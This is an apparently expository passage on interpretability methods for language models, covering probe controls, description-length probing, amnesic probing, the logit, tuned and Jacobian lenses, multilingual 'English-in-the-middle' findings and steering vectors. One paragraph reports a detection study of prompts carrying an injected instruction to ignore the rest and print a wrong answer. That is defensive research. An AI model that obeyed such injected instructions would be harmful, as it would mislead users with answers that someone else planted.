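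A control therefore works best when researchers design it around the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the right answer. Hidden states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every hidden state at a position the same random label, so a probe can predict those labels only by recovering the position. Another shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis had a higher AUC than the shuffled version, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, which shows that they had picked up more than position.

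Description-length probing takes a different approach and counts effort as well as accuracy. Imagine that two people both have the hidden states, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both train the same probe on everything sent so far. Each new label then costs its surprisal under the current probe:

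$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_i \mid h_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ stands for the probe trained on the blocks before label $i$. With 1,000 yes/no labels and no help from the hidden states, the total is 1,000 bits. Suppose one probe guesses for the first 100 labels and then needs 0.2 bits for each of the rest, giving 100 + 180 = 280 bits. Another needs 600 labels before it does equally well, giving 600 + 80 = 680 bits. Both end up equally accurate, but the property was much easier to learn from the first probe's hidden states.

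*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) presents this as a way to avoid the tuning that control tasks require. It uses the two-hidden-layer probe that Hewitt and Liang had found to have low selectivity, and does not adjust the probe's settings. An earlier result also suggests that ease of learning is worth measuring. According to Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that when probes had plenty of training data, they predicted part-of-speech tags almost equally well from trained and untrained networks, but with less data, the trained networks were clearly better.

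### Is the information used?

None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe found. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared how well probes could recover syntax from 32 open-weight language models with how well those models did on tests of particular rules of English grammar. The probe results did not predict the test results, so a better probe score is a poor reason to expect better grammar. Because the study compared models with each other, it leaves open whether any one of them uses the syntax that a probe finds in it.

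A more direct test removes the information and lets the rest of the network run. For a yes/no property, let $w$ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The experimenter subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w.$$

With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, $w \cdot h = 2$, so $h' = h - 2w = (0.8, -0.6)$. After every hidden state is changed in this way, the probe gives them all the same score. A newly trained probe may still find the property along another direction, so the experimenter repeats the process until linear probes do no better than guessing, and then measures how much the network's output has changed.

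Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this test in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. In BERT, how easily a probe could decode a property did not predict how much removing that property harmed the model's word predictions. LEACE, a method from 2023, replaces the repeated rounds with one calculation. It makes the average hidden state identical for every value of the property, so a linear probe can do no better than a constant guess.

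Removal tests need controls too. Deleting any directions damages a hidden state, so experimenters also delete the same number of random directions for comparison, as in the study of a puzzle-solving network described earlier. A direction may also carry other properties that tend to occur with the one of interest, and losing those could cause the harm. If removal has no effect, the network may still be using the property in a non-linear form or from another position.

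Editing can give more specific evidence. Instead of deleting a property, the experimenter moves the hidden state to the other side of the probe's boundary:

$$h' = h - 2\,(w \cdot h + b)\,w.$$

If the property is whether the subject of a sentence is plural, the edit should make the model switch from "is" to "are". General damage might make the model worse at choosing verbs but would be unlikely to produce this switch consistently.

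The chain-of-thought study reverses the usual order by patching in hidden states before training probes. It records which states recover the right answer, then trains probes to predict success. The labels therefore record an effect on the network's output, whereas part-of-speech tags come from human annotators and may not correspond to anything the network uses. Still, a direction that predicts success may not cause it. To test that, the experimenter would have to edit the hidden states along that direction.

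### From the hidden states to the final logits

A network's output can also contain information that plays no part in its answer. In the study of picture questions described earlier, Fedzechkina and colleagues compared how much linear probes could recover at several stages between the hidden states and the answer. One stage was the output of the tuned lens, which fits an adjustment to each layer so that the model's own unembedding can decode it. They applied the lens throughout the network and kept only the scores for "yes" and "no", which gave two numbers per layer, or 66 to 82 in total depending on the model. For a fair comparison, they also took the same total number of logits from the final layer, choosing the tokens that reached the highest values anywhere in the training data.

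The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-11B on computer-generated scenes. The first four columns give accuracy for the object in the question, and the last gives the average error in counting the other objects.

| What the probe received | Colour | Shape | Material | Size | Error in count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Hidden state, best layer | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
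| Tuned-lens scores for "yes" and "no", all layers | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 1.32 |
| As many final logits | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.18 |
| The same, with only the top 20 visible per question | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1.60 |
| Final logits for "yes" and "no" only | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.78 |

Probes of the hidden states identified the shape of the object in the question perfectly in all three models. For the colour, size, material and shape of background objects, their accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.87, where guessing gives 0.50. Fedzechkina and colleagues describe the hidden-state results as "near-ceiling", which fits the first result better than the others. The two final logits predicted the type of noise in a picture with an accuracy between 0.37 and 0.51, where guessing gives 0.33, so the paper is generous in calling this accuracy high.

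More surprisingly, a few dozen final logits contained about as much information as the tuned-lens scores from every layer. Each logit is a weighted sum of the entries in the normalised final hidden state, so a linear probe on 80 logits amounts to a probe on that hidden state restricted to 80 directions. Anyone who can obtain the logits could therefore learn more about a picture than they were meant to be told, and many companies' interfaces expose the top 20. Even with only those 20, a probe trained on 100 questions did better than guessing in the two tasks where the researchers varied the amount of training data.

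According to Fedzechkina and colleagues, most of this extra information made no practical difference to the probability of "yes" or "no". So even at the very end of the network, a probe can decode information that the network doesn't use.

How tuned-lens scores compare with final logits depends partly on the probe. On ordinary photographs, linear probes on the tuned-lens scores detected whether a person was present with an accuracy of 0.69 to 0.75, slightly below the 0.73 to 0.84 from the same number of final logits. A small convolutional network reading the same tuned-lens scores reached 0.90 to 0.93, so the linear probes had missed much of the information in those scores. The researchers did not try the convolutional network on the logits.

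All these accuracies were measured on held-out images of the same kind as the training images. Researchers often want to use a probe on other kinds of input, but testing it on held-out images from the same dataset cannot show whether that would work. The study fitted new probes for the photographs, so its results do not show whether a colour probe trained on computer-generated cubes would work on a picture of a car.

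## How can a middle layer be read with the model's own vocabulary?

To train a probe, researchers need labelled examples, and the finished probe can answer only the question those labels were about. The logit lens needs no labels and no training. It applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding to the hidden state of an earlier layer:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

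Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities, as it does at the last layer. The final hidden state is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, so the lens in effect sets those additions to zero. At the last layer there are no later additions, so the lens gives exactly the model's own output.

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of Illinois is", and consider only two candidates, "Chicago" and the right answer, "Springfield". Ignoring normalisation, let the lens give these logits at three successive layers:

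| Layer | Logit for "Chicago" | Logit for "Springfield" | Probability of "Chicago" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Second | 1.5 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 0.12 |

The leading answer changes from "Chicago" to "Springfield" at the second layer. Each step lowers the logit for "Chicago" by 0.5 and raises the logit for "Springfield" by 1, yet the probability of "Chicago" falls by 0.35 in the first step and 0.26 in the second. A sharp change in probability therefore does not reliably show that a layer did more than its neighbours. These probabilities also compare only the two words. Over the whole vocabulary, both words could have very low probabilities at all three layers.

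### What the lens showed in GPT-2

The method comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Nostalgebraist applied it to the largest version of GPT-2 (2019), which has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers per hidden state, using the abstract of the paper on its successor, GPT-3, as the text. In the earliest layers, the top tokens were often nonsense. Later layers gave wrong but sensible guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle of the network, the model's final answer was usually among the top candidates, and the probabilities then moved gradually towards their final values. Some words skipped stages.

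After "GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor" and a later one was the correct "oregressive". But later guesses were not always right. After "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the final one was a comma, but the text continued with "billion".

The lens can fail to show information that the network has at a given layer. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a sentence beginning "Sometimes, when people say plasma" and then one beginning "Other times, when people say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers, even though the network must have kept some record of it to copy it.

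It isn't obvious why the lens works, since the training loss applies only to the last layer. A network could rotate its hidden states at every layer without losing any information, and the unembedding would then produce gibberish everywhere except at the end. The post suggests two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. First, with residual connections, each layer only adds to the hidden state, so a direction tends to keep its meaning from layer to layer. Second, weight decay, a training penalty on the sum of squared weights, favours many small changes over one large change. One change of size 1 adds 1² = 1 to this sum, whereas ten changes of size 0.1 add only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1.

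In GPT-2, nostalgebraist found that the probabilities after the first layer already looked more like the final output than like the input. This explanation implies gradual change from the start, so it doesn't fit that result. GPT-2 uses the same table for embedding and unembedding, so the lens should recover the input token from the input embedding. If change were gradual, early layers should still resemble the input.

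An addendum written after readers' comments made this less puzzling. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is not a true distance, and measuring divergence from the input showed a much smaller jump. The input token also often still ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of about 50,000 tokens, and the first "plasma" stayed especially high. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words so that later layers can copy them. The pieces of "GPT" did not fit this guess, because the layers did not preserve them well.

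### Where the raw lens fails

The lens works less well on many other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that it gave no plausible predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the input word rather than a plausible next token. A researcher comparing models could easily mistake these failures of the lens for differences in what the models compute.

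Even where the top words look sensible, their probabilities can be systematically wrong. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large body of text, once with the lens at layer $\ell$ ($\bar q_\ell$) and once at the final layer ($\bar p$), and measured the bias as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_\ell).$$

The lens's bias was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. On a weighted geometric average, the lens gave the tokens that the final layer favours about 1/16 to 1/32 of the probability that layer gave them. For comparison, the bias between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model was only 0.0068 bits.

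Bias makes changes across layers hard to interpret. If the lens underrates "the" at every middle layer, whatever the text, the probability it gives to "the" will rise towards the end of every forward pass, so the rise doesn't show how the model processed a particular sentence.

Belrose and colleagues identify two causes. The later layers' additions do not average to zero, so leaving them out shifts the result. The format of the hidden states also changes gradually with depth. In Pythia 12B, two entries of the hidden state become extremely variable at layer 4 and dominate comparisons between layers. With those two removed, the statistical structure of the hidden states still differs more between layers that are further apart.

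### The tuned lens

The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer before the unembedding. FAR and EleutherAI's *Tuned Lens*, the documentation for the method's software, explains that representations may be rotated, shifted or stretched from one layer to the next. An affine map, which multiplies the hidden state by a matrix and adds a constant vector, can undo all three:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U.$$

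Suppose the hidden state has only two entries, and the unembedding takes the logit for "Chicago" from the first and the logit for "Springfield" from the second. If a middle layer stores them the other way round, its hidden state might be (3, 1), and the raw lens would wrongly favour "Chicago". A matrix that swaps the entries gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}3\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\ 3\end{pmatrix},$$

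which favours "Springfield".

Belrose and colleagues freeze the model and choose $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to bring the lens's probabilities $q_\ell$ as close as possible to the model's final probabilities $p_L$, on average over many texts:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_L \,\|\, q_\ell)\big].$$

The lens is trained to match the model's own output, whether or not that output is true. If the model answers "Chicago", the lens is trained towards "Chicago". This makes the lens less likely than an ordinary probe to learn facts that the model itself does not output, because training does not reward it for doing so.

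The maps are much smaller than a new unembedding for every layer would be. For GPT-2, each map has 1,600 × 1,600 + 1,600, or about 2.6 million, adjustable values, compared with about 80 million for an unembedding. Training used about 66 million tokens and took less than an hour for all layers on a machine with eight graphics processors.

In every model family tested, the tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal in bits, so a perplexity of 8 is like choosing among eight equally likely words. The tuned lens also had much less bias, and its maps usually worked on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss. Maps trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chatbot made by training LLaMA further.

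These results show that the tuned lens predicts the output well, but it could be using information that the model ignores. To test this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction in the hidden state whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. They then removed each direction from the model's hidden states by replacing the value along it with its average, and ran the remaining layers.

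At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, directions that had a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model (Spearman rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings). No direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. Every direction tested had at least a slight effect on the model, including some that hardly affected the lens, so the lens may miss part of what the model uses.

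The researchers also tested whether changing a hidden state affects the lens and the model in the same way. They replaced the part of the state along the ten most influential directions with the corresponding part from a different text. In Pythia 160M, the changes in the lens's probabilities and in the model's final output were more similar at later layers. At every layer, this similarity was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

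The researchers also tested whether the tuned lens could help detect malicious instructions in a prompt. They gave Pythia 12B multiple-choice questions, some with an added instruction to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. They then used outlier detectors to look for the altered prompts, based on how the answers' probabilities changed across layers. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, one detector had an AUC of 1.00 with the tuned lens and 0.61 with the logit lens. But a simpler method, which used the hidden state at one middle layer without decoding it into words, also scored 1.00, and the tuned lens clearly beat this method on only one of the nine tasks.

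A more basic drawback of the tuned lens is that it can hide intermediate steps. At layer 20, for example, its output is the best prediction of the final answer that an affine map can make from that layer. If later layers regularly turn one kind of word into another, the map may learn to make the same change, and the earlier word then disappears from the readout. This doesn't matter for every question, but it matters a great deal for research on whether multilingual models use English internally. The developers of the Jacobian lens, a newer readout, have also criticised the tuned lens.

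### English words in the middle layers

In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2, whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. In one example, the model had to translate the French "fleur" into Chinese. The final layer gave the correct character, 花, but in the middle layers the logit lens gave the English word "flower". The researchers used 139 Chinese words that, like their English translations, are single tokens, so they could take the probability of both the Chinese and the English word directly from the lens.

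In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the probabilities for the translation prompts were close to uniform over the 32,000 tokens up to layer 40. From layer 41 to layer 70, the correct English word was more probable than the Chinese one. The Chinese word became more probable only in the last ten layers. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the probability of Chinese rose alongside that of English from the start, but with most other languages English still came first.

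Wendler and colleagues think Llama 2's middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words because of the training data. They consider this more likely than the model translating into English and back. They measured how closely the hidden states lined up with the vectors for the tokens in the vocabulary, relative to how closely a random token's own vector does. This was only about 20% until layer 70, then rose to about 30%, so much of what the middle layers contained had little to do with immediately predicting the next token.

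In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue that English plays a stronger role. They had four models write whole sentences and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared at an earlier layer. While Llama-3.1-70B was writing a French sentence about a boat, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared first in English, but "du" and "le" did not. More generally, nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. Words such as prepositions and articles seldom did in Llama or Aya-23, a model trained on 23 languages.

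For Mandarin, the share of words that appeared first in English was 71% in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Shared spellings can't inflate these figures as they can for Dutch, where "water" is spelled the same as in English.

Schut and colleagues also changed the hidden states. They used steering, which adds a chosen vector to a hidden state during the forward pass:

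$$h_\ell' = h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ points towards a topic, such as animals, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Vectors calculated from English sentences were better at making the models write about a topic in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin than vectors calculated from sentences in the target language. This evidence doesn't depend on the lens, but it may have another explanation. Models that have seen far more English might yield cleaner vectors from English sentences.

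The choice of readout affects how much English appears in the hidden states. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) compared the logit lens, the tuned lens and a Gaussian mixture model on the same hidden states. The mixture model didn't use the vocabulary. It described each language's hidden states at a layer as a cluster and estimated which cluster a new hidden state belonged to. On open-ended questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave considerably more English than the other two methods, which favoured the language of the question.

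This does not show that the English words are an artefact, because the two alternative methods have biases of their own. The tuned lens is trained to match the final output, which is normally in the language of the question. This is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The clusters are fitted to hidden states from text in each language, so they may detect the language of the prompt rather than any language the model uses in its middle layers. Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no known right answer to check the methods against.

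The logit lens's bias cannot easily explain the whole English phase either. A general preference for English tokens would not by itself select "flower" for a prompt about a flower, so the middle layers must already contain something about the meaning. Once that information is present, the preference could determine whether the lens gives "flower" or 花. This would fit Wendler and colleagues' account, in which concepts lie near English words, better than it would fit literal translation.

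The training data also matter. In translation between non-English languages, Bayazit and colleagues found high probabilities for English words in Llama-2-7B, lower ones in Aya-23-8B and the lowest in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three. Results from Llama 2 therefore don't generalize well to models trained on a more balanced mix of languages.

Newer reasoning models also still differ from one another. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of the reasoning that three models write before answering. Qwen-3 shifted towards English at an earlier layer than Swallow and CAT-Thinking, which differed from each other mainly in the last few layers. The study could only separate English tokens from all others, because Japanese and Chinese share many characters. The paper describes the lens results as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

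### Latin letters on the way to other scripts

When a language isn't written in Latin letters, the intermediate form can be the right word spelled in Latin letters. Saji, Husain and colleagues (*RomanLens*, 2025) had Llama-2 7B translate the French word for "door" into Hindi. Between layers 20 and 29, the logit lens showed pieces of the Hindi word as "darwaza" before the Hindi script appeared. When the researchers asked for the answer in Latin letters, it emerged one or two layers earlier than it did in the native script. Like Wendler and colleagues, they avoided the tuned lens in case it hid the intermediate form.

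In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern when models rewrite a word in another script. In one example, Llama-2-13B had to write "kaduva", the Malayalam word for "tiger", in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi. Pieces of the word in Latin letters appeared first, even though neither the input nor the output used them. In a larger test of over 130 words, the researchers counted how often the lens's top token was a Latin-letter piece of the right word with a probability above 0.1. Such pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five target scripts, and more often than in the earlier study of translation.

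The vocabulary may exaggerate this effect. The lens can only give tokens from the model's vocabulary, and Llama 3 splits Devanagari characters into fragments that are unreadable on their own, while a piece of a word in Latin letters is easier to recognise. Wendler and colleagues suspected something similar in their data, where the detour through English seemed weaker for words that had their own token.

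In the script study, Gurgurov and colleagues also took 900 sentences written in both native script and Latin letters, averaged the difference between the two versions' hidden states, and added it at every layer. This usually switched the script of the output while largely preserving its meaning. A vector made from Hindi and Arabic also switched Russian, Greek and Thai to Latin letters in most cases. In the opposite direction, away from Latin letters, the effect was erratic, with Polish drifting towards Cyrillic and French towards Arabic script.

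They also traced the choice of script to particular attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on Hindi prompts in Latin letters and replaced the outputs of five heads with those from the same prompts in Devanagari. Doing this at every generated token produced answers in Devanagari for all 70 test prompts, while doing it only at the first token did so for 36%. Replacing the outputs of five randomly chosen heads never had this effect. The equivalent replacement in the other direction switched answers from Devanagari to Latin letters 77% of the time. When the researchers set the outputs of the ten most important heads to zero, 20% of the Devanagari prompts produced answers in Latin letters, but no Latin-letter prompts produced answers in Devanagari.

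These experiments show that a few heads can control the script, and they suggest that Latin letters are the model's default. They don't show that the model needs the Latin-letter pieces found by the lens to produce the native script. To test that, the experimenters would have to remove those pieces from the middle layers and see whether the model could still produce the right word in the native script. Gurgurov and colleagues treat the lens as evidence of what can be decoded, not of what causes the output.

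### Does a readable word show where to intervene?

Steering might be especially effective at layers where the logit lens finds the relevant word. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this with groups of prompts that each have a one-token answer, such as the continent a country is in. The lens's accuracy at each layer was the share of prompts for which the right token ranked first. The steering vector was the average hidden state for prompts with a given answer minus the average for prompts with other answers. Billa added this vector to the hidden states of prompts with other answers and measured how much the probability of the given answer rose.

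Across 24 groups with two possible answers each, the lens's highest accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the lens's highest accuracy was 0.70 for continents, and steering raised the target's probability by 0.77. For most concepts involving odd and even numbers, accuracy was below 0.05 and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

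Part of this correlation comes from groups near zero on both measures. Among groups with lens accuracy above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B, though it stayed at 0.84 or higher in three other models. Depth could also explain the correlation, since both measures rise towards the end of the network. In a separate analysis of five broader groups in Gemma, a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for layer position.

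There were also exceptions. In one group about odd and even numbers, the lens was right 27% of the time, but steering changed the probability by only 0.003, because the vector did not point towards the word "odd". For gender, the lens was right 50% of the time and steering changed the probability by 0.012. That vector pointed towards "she", but the word already had a probability of about 0.4.

The logit lens was also better than the tuned lens for choosing which layer to steer. The table shows the results for the five broader groups in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0. Each percentage is the effect of steering at the lens's most accurate layer, as a share of the effect at the best layer found by trying them all.

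| Group of prompts | Best layer for steering | Logit lens: layer chosen | Share of best effect | Tuned lens: layer chosen | Share of best effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 8% |
| Arithmetic | 23 | 23 | 100% | 25 | −2% |
| Sequences | 24 | 24 | 100% | 21 | 47% |
| Word changes | 23 | 24 | 99.7% | 22 | 88% |
| Geography | 22 | 25 | 0.1% | 22 | 100% |

Two of these comparisons rest on very little data, because Billa calculated the analogy vector from only three prompts with the target answer and the word-change vector from four. Still, the logit lens's advantage has a plausible explanation. The layers after a late intervention change little, so the model passes the added vector almost directly to the unembedding, which the logit lens also uses, without a trained correction. This makes the high correlation between its predictions and the effect less surprising.

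Trained probes were a much worse guide to where steering works. One probe classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma, including early layers where steering had no effect. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch for emotion in models that accept text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the probe that transferred best from sound and images to text was at the last of 28 layers. Adding a vector for joy there raised the joy in the model's writing by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than a random vector did.

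Adding the vector at four earlier layers at once raised joy by 0.55. Wang and colleagues report this as 26 times the effect at the last layer, but it compares four interventions with one. At a single earlier layer the effect was 0.15, about seven times that at the last layer, and its confidence interval just included zero. Their logit-lens analysis showed the model settling on particular words after the layers where steering worked best. So steering the tone worked best before the emotion was readable with the lens.

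Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, reports an even larger separation. Nadaf's function vectors are the difference between hidden states from prompts with worked examples of a task and hidden states from prompts without any. They are meant to make a model carry out the task, such as naming a country's capital. Nadaf tested 12 tasks in each of six models, for 72 combinations, and counted steering, or reading with the lens, as successful if its accuracy was above 10%. Both succeeded in 58 combinations, only steering in ten, only reading in three, and neither in one.

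In one version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time. Without steering, the lens ranked the capital among its top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer. A simplified tuned lens, which could rescale and shift each entry of the hidden state but not mix entries, closed only one of 14 such gaps between steering and the lens (this check counted gaps slightly more broadly). A small non-linear probe, with a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. In those five, the information was present in a form the unembedding could not decode.

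However, the scoring probably exaggerates the gap. Nadaf counted a steered answer as right if it appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token. The best lens score for capitals was 5.6%, at layer 32. This is the last layer, where the lens should match the model's own output, so the score suggests that the unsteered model was not about to name the capital, at least not in its next token. Even after successful steering, the lens gave the capital for at most 7.8% of prompts, which is hard to explain if the capital was usually the next token.

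The two kinds of vector also work differently. Billa's vectors push a model towards one particular next word and work best in late layers, where the lens can usually read that word. Nadaf's vectors work best in early layers, and decoding them mostly gave unrelated word fragments, even when steering was over 90% accurate. If such a vector specifies the task, later layers still have to compute the answer, so there is little reason to expect the lens to find the answer at the layer where the vector is added.

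## What do newer readouts find that next-word lenses miss?

The logit lens and the tuned lens express a hidden state as a prediction of the next word. But a hidden state can also contain information that the model needs several words later, or an unwritten step towards an answer. To find such information, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Another recent readout, the natural language autoencoder, describes a hidden state in whole sentences.

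### How the Jacobian lens works

The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to a hidden state would alter the final hidden states. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{L,t'}$ the final hidden state at the same position or a later one. The table gives the rate at which each entry of $h_{L,t'}$ changes with each entry of $h_{\ell,t}$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, and over present and later positions within each text:

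$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts},\;t,\;t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

To read a hidden state, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own normalisation and unembedding:

$$\mathrm{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell)\,W_U.$$

The logit lens, $\mathrm{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U$, is the special case of this formula in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Using the logit lens therefore means assuming that a change at a middle layer reaches the end of the network unaltered.

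Take again the middle layer that stores the entries for "Chicago" and "Springfield" the other way round, so that the logit lens wrongly reads its hidden state (3, 1) as "Chicago". Raising the first entry by 0.01 raises the second entry of the final hidden state by 0.01, and vice versa. In one text, raising the first entry also raises the first final entry by 0.004, and in another text it lowers it by 0.004. These side effects cancel in the average:

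$$\frac12\left[\begin{pmatrix}0.4 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}-0.4 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\right]=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying (3, 1) by this matrix gives (1, 3), so the Jacobian lens correctly favours "Springfield". Averaging keeps a direction's usual effect but drops effects that occur only in a particular text.

The later positions matter because models often retrieve information before they need it. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic commissioned. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model already retrieves "basketball" at "Jordan", where "basketball" is very unlikely to be the next word. A readout limited to next-word predictions can easily miss it.

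### A calculation the model never writes down

Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's chatbots, to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". The model's output contained only that sentence. They applied the lens partway through the word "crookedly". In the earlier layers the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math", in later ones "nine", and in still later ones "seven". In the last few layers it gave "edly", the next piece of the word the model was copying.

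Across many trials with sums and with categories such as citrus fruits, the target reached the top of the readout most often when the model was told to concentrate on it, less often when it was told to ignore it, and almost never when it was given no instruction about the target. People have a similar difficulty when they are told not to think of a white bear.

A longer calculation shows the order of the steps more clearly. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly completed "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens, 21 reached the top rank at a relative depth of about 0.71, 42 reached it about 0.08 later, and 49 reached it only in the final layers.

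### Swapping one concept for another

To test whether the model uses the concepts in these readouts, Gurnee and colleagues edited the hidden states. For each token, the lens defines a direction in the hidden state, which they call a lens vector. Moving the hidden state along this direction raises the token's score. To swap "Soccer" for "Rugby", they measured how much of each lens vector a hidden state contained, exchanged the two amounts and left the rest alone. If $c_s$ and $c_r$ are the amounts and $v_s$ and $v_r$ the lens vectors, then

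$$h' = h + (c_r - c_s)(v_s - v_r).$$

With $c_s = 3$ and $c_r = 1$, the edit removes two units of "Soccer" and adds two units of "Rugby".

In the first experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from one of 14 categories, such as sports or countries, and then name it. After a swap, the new item was among the model's five most probable answers in 88% of trials. The researchers excluded items that were already in the top ten before the swap.

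They then tested whether any other representation of the concept would have worked equally well. They took the hidden state just before the model answered "Tell me about" a concept, subtracted the average for 100 other concepts, and split the result into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it had far more effect than swapping the remainder, even with both edits scaled to the same size.

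The second experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens gave "spider" at middle layers, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Here the researchers obtained the intermediate concept from other prompts that implied it and split it in the same way, using 25 lens vectors.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item in the top five | Two-step questions: new answer ranked first |
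|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the concept inside the lens space | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the lens part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The first column's results follow partly from how the lens works, because lens vectors are defined as directions that make the model more likely to say a word. The second column is more informative, because "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer. There, the remainder changed 28% of answers. But most of this effect disappeared when the researchers kept the lens part fixed, which suggests that later layers had used the remainder to rebuild the concept in the lens space.

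Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the "spider" vector had worked because it contained a little of "8", both swaps should have worked at the same layers.

The swaps also failed often. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a swap of "France" for "China" that correctly changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. In the full test, which also covered months, animals and number words, 76 of 192 swaps put the right new answer first. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Countries worked best and number words poorly, mostly because the original concept was hardly present in the lens.

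### Information the lens does not show

Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model can use information that does not appear in the lens. Sonnet 4.5 could continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, which requires keeping track of line length, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When they asked the model how long a line was, numbers appeared at 20 positions and it answered 46. Replacing the lens vectors for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65, but did not change where the model broke its lines.

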